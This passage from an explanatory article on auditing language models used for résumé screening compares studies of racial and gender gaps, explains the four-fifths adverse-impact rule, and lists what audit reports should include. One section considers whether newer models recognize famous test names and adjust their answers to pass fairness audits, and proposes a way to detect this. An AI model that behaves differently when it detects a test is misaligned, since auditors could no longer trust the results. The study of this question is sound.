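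The question each test asked could explain some of the disagreement about GPT-3.5. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model approved 91% of applicants, so only the weakest could be rejected, whereas An and colleagues' cutoff passed about a third. Heckman and Siegelman's point about unequal spreads would fit both results for sex if the model treats women as more variable than men, but that is only a guess. An and colleagues calculated gaps at cutoffs from 60 to 85, so their scores could help test this guess.

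A forced choice can make a preference look larger. In Yin and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, a lead of 9.6 percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, the same model favored women by 1.85 points. These results may well reflect the same preference.

Results also depend on the documents and the context around them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in models where a simple instruction against bias had seemed to work. Gao and colleagues' prompt named the company but did not describe its culture or selectivity. Gaebler and colleagues checked one part of the context by replacing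 their racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5's pattern stayed the same.

Differences between individual names probably don't explain Gaebler and colleagues' result, which hardly changed when they allowed each name its own effect. Gao and colleagues allowed for similarities between answers about the same job advertisement, but not between answers about the same name. Their confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow for conclusions about Black and white names in general.

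Random noise probably doesn't explain opposite results in samples this large, but it was poorly measured, which leaves other questions open. In Gao and colleagues' test of race, GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, made different decisions in 11.7% of pairs, with almost no overall gap between races. Nobody ran the same text twice, so those differences could come from the names or from the model's own inconsistency. The model also approved 13% of applicants in the test of race and 45% in the test of sex, though the advertisements and the question were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain why. The profiles may have changed between the two tests, or the service may have run the model differently. An and colleagues' 500 subsamples don't measure inconsistency either, because they reuse existing answers.

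Some tests appear to disagree because they cover different kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found discrimination especially against Black men, as An and colleagues did. But Wilson and Caliskan simulated software that retrieves résumés to match a job, not software that rates one applicant at a time.

Rereading the studies cannot show which of these explanations is right. Three sets of documents and three questions could be combined into nine tests of GPT-3.5. The published studies ran three of the nine, and no two of those share documents or a question, so either could explain any difference in results. The names also differ, and the model versions may too. Vohra and Ravikiran make the same point about this literature in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. To separate the causes, one team would have to run all nine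 combinations on a single version of the model while that version is still available.

### Whether newer models have learned the experiment

Gao and colleagues took some of the names they tested from the lists in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, which has been famous for two decades. A newer model's training data may include so much about Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal that those names make it behave as it would in a test of discrimination. None of the three studies checked for this. Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both suspect post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, and both explanations could be true.

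Familiar names may not explain everything. Gaebler and colleagues took their names from North Carolina's voter records and still found a tilt toward minorities. GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly included the original study, yet the model favored white names in Gao and colleagues' test. A model that recognized a fairness test and adjusted its answers to pass should treat the two applicants equally, not favor the Black one. Larger models also seem more likely to recognize a test, but the largest tilt toward Black names came from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested.

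The results with no gap are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini, a model from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. This could be because the model is fair or because it recognized the experiment and adjusted its answers.

A tester could compare the famous names with names that appear on no published list but that the model associates just as strongly with each race. If the gap changes, familiarity is a likely cause. Detecting a change takes a large sample when the gap is small. GPT-4o-mini's gap in favor of Black names was 0.61 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The difference between two such gaps would have a margin of about 0.37, so the tester would probably not detect a change even if the new names halved the gap. Halving would be easy to detect for Llama 3.1 8B, whose gap was 3.01 points. The tester should also keep the new names private until the test is over,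 since a published list can end up in the next model's training data.

### What happened to real applicants

An and colleagues estimate that gaps like theirs could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 white women in the United States, even if employers used such models only for entry-level jobs. The estimate applies the gap from one test, at one assumed cutoff, to the whole labor force. Employers use different cutoffs, add their own instructions and may have people review the results.

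Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied recommendations that a system had actually made. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics had screened every applicant with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from other people who had played the games. The models were not language models and did not use résumés or names as inputs.

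Under US guidelines, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. After correction for multiple comparisons, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions were often popular, and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. The researchers' summary for the public, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 25.9% figure as the share of Black *applicants* affected, but that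 share was 30.7%.

The summary explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and the same number of applicants from each group in each job, the two patterns cancel:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50% | 70% | 1.40 |
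| Finance job | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

Cancellation this extreme was probably rare at pymetrics, where only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution is more likely to explain most of the difference. Suppose a tool recommends 58% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants for each of nine jobs, but 58% and 40% for a tenth. The tenth job fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.69, but the ten jobs combined pass with 0.92. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different employers. An audit that followed this example could miss a failure like the one in the tenth job.

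### Why a clean paired test can go with unequal outcomes

The pymetrics models would pass any name-swap test, because their inputs did not include names. Their racial disparities came from differences in how applicants played the games and from how each model weighted those differences.

The payroll model could produce the same combination of results. Suppose it ignores names and shortlists everyone with three years of experience, which 60% of the company's white applicants and 45% of its Black applicants have. Swapping names changes nothing, because both versions list the same experience, but the ratio of shortlisting rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Conversely, if the company's Black applicants had stronger records on average, a penalty for their names could leave the two groups with equal shortlisting rates.

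Gaebler and colleagues measured both kinds of disparity on the same job applications. Their name swaps produced gaps of a few percentage points, mostly in favor of women and minorities. But when they compared the real applicants, almost all of the eleven models could have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some rating cutoff. Removing names and pronouns made little difference to the ratios of selection rates between groups. With only 801 applicants, these ratios are imprecise, especially for strict models. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant the top rating, so its ratio at that cutoff was zero.

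Adverse impact does not by itself show that a system is unlawful or that its recommendations are wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they don't know whom the employers hired. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race. The data end in 2022 and concern games, so they can't show how often today's language models produce similar disparities when reading résumés.

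The records do show what can happen when many employers depend on one supplier. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. In Kline and colleagues' field experiment, by contrast, rejections by different employers were roughly independent. If the payroll model narrowly rejects Jamal because of his name, every employer that uses the same model for a similar job may reject him too. A small average gap in a paired test doesn't show how often that gap would affect the same person.

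### What to include in a report

The disagreements above would be easier to resolve if every report gave the exact model version, the selection rate for each group and the number of split pairs in each direction. Gao and colleagues report the split pairs, so readers can recalculate the gaps, but they give only one overall selection rate for each model. A report should also count unusable answers by group, because dropping them could leave different sets of applications in the groups being compared. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, gave no usable rating 25.7% of the time, and the rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for white applicants.

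The payroll tester's report might include the following, with invented results:

| What to report | Payroll test |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, dates of the calls, settings, seeds and full prompt |
| Cue | Every name and its source, how often the model recognized the intended race, and the gap for each pair of names |
| Base documents | 200 synthetic résumés from five scaffolds: 60 weak, 80 borderline, 60 strong |
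| Differences between variants | The name line only, confirmed by a text diff |
| Unusable answers | None under either set of names |
| Shortlisting rates | 52% under white names, 46% under Black names |
| Split pairs | 21 favored the white name, 9 the Black name |
| Gap | 6 percentage points, 95% interval 0.7 to 11.3, for these names |
| Instability floor | 13% under white names, 14% under Black names |
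| Placebo | Gaps of up to 3 points between two sets of white names |
| Sensitivity | The analysis detected a planted six-point gap about half the time |
| Comparisons | The one chosen in advance, and every other one made |
| Other questions and cues | Separate results for the 0-to-100 scores and for the accountants' associations |
| Real outcomes | Not measured |

To judge a claim that there is no important gap, readers also need to know the equivalence margin, which is the largest gap the test treats as unimportant. For any subgroup result, they need to check that both sets of names appeared on the same résumés.

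The tester should also publish the documents and the model's individual answers, unless the names must stay private for a later test. Other researchers could then test a new model on the same résumés, or calculate a comparison the report left out, such as the gap between Black men and white men.
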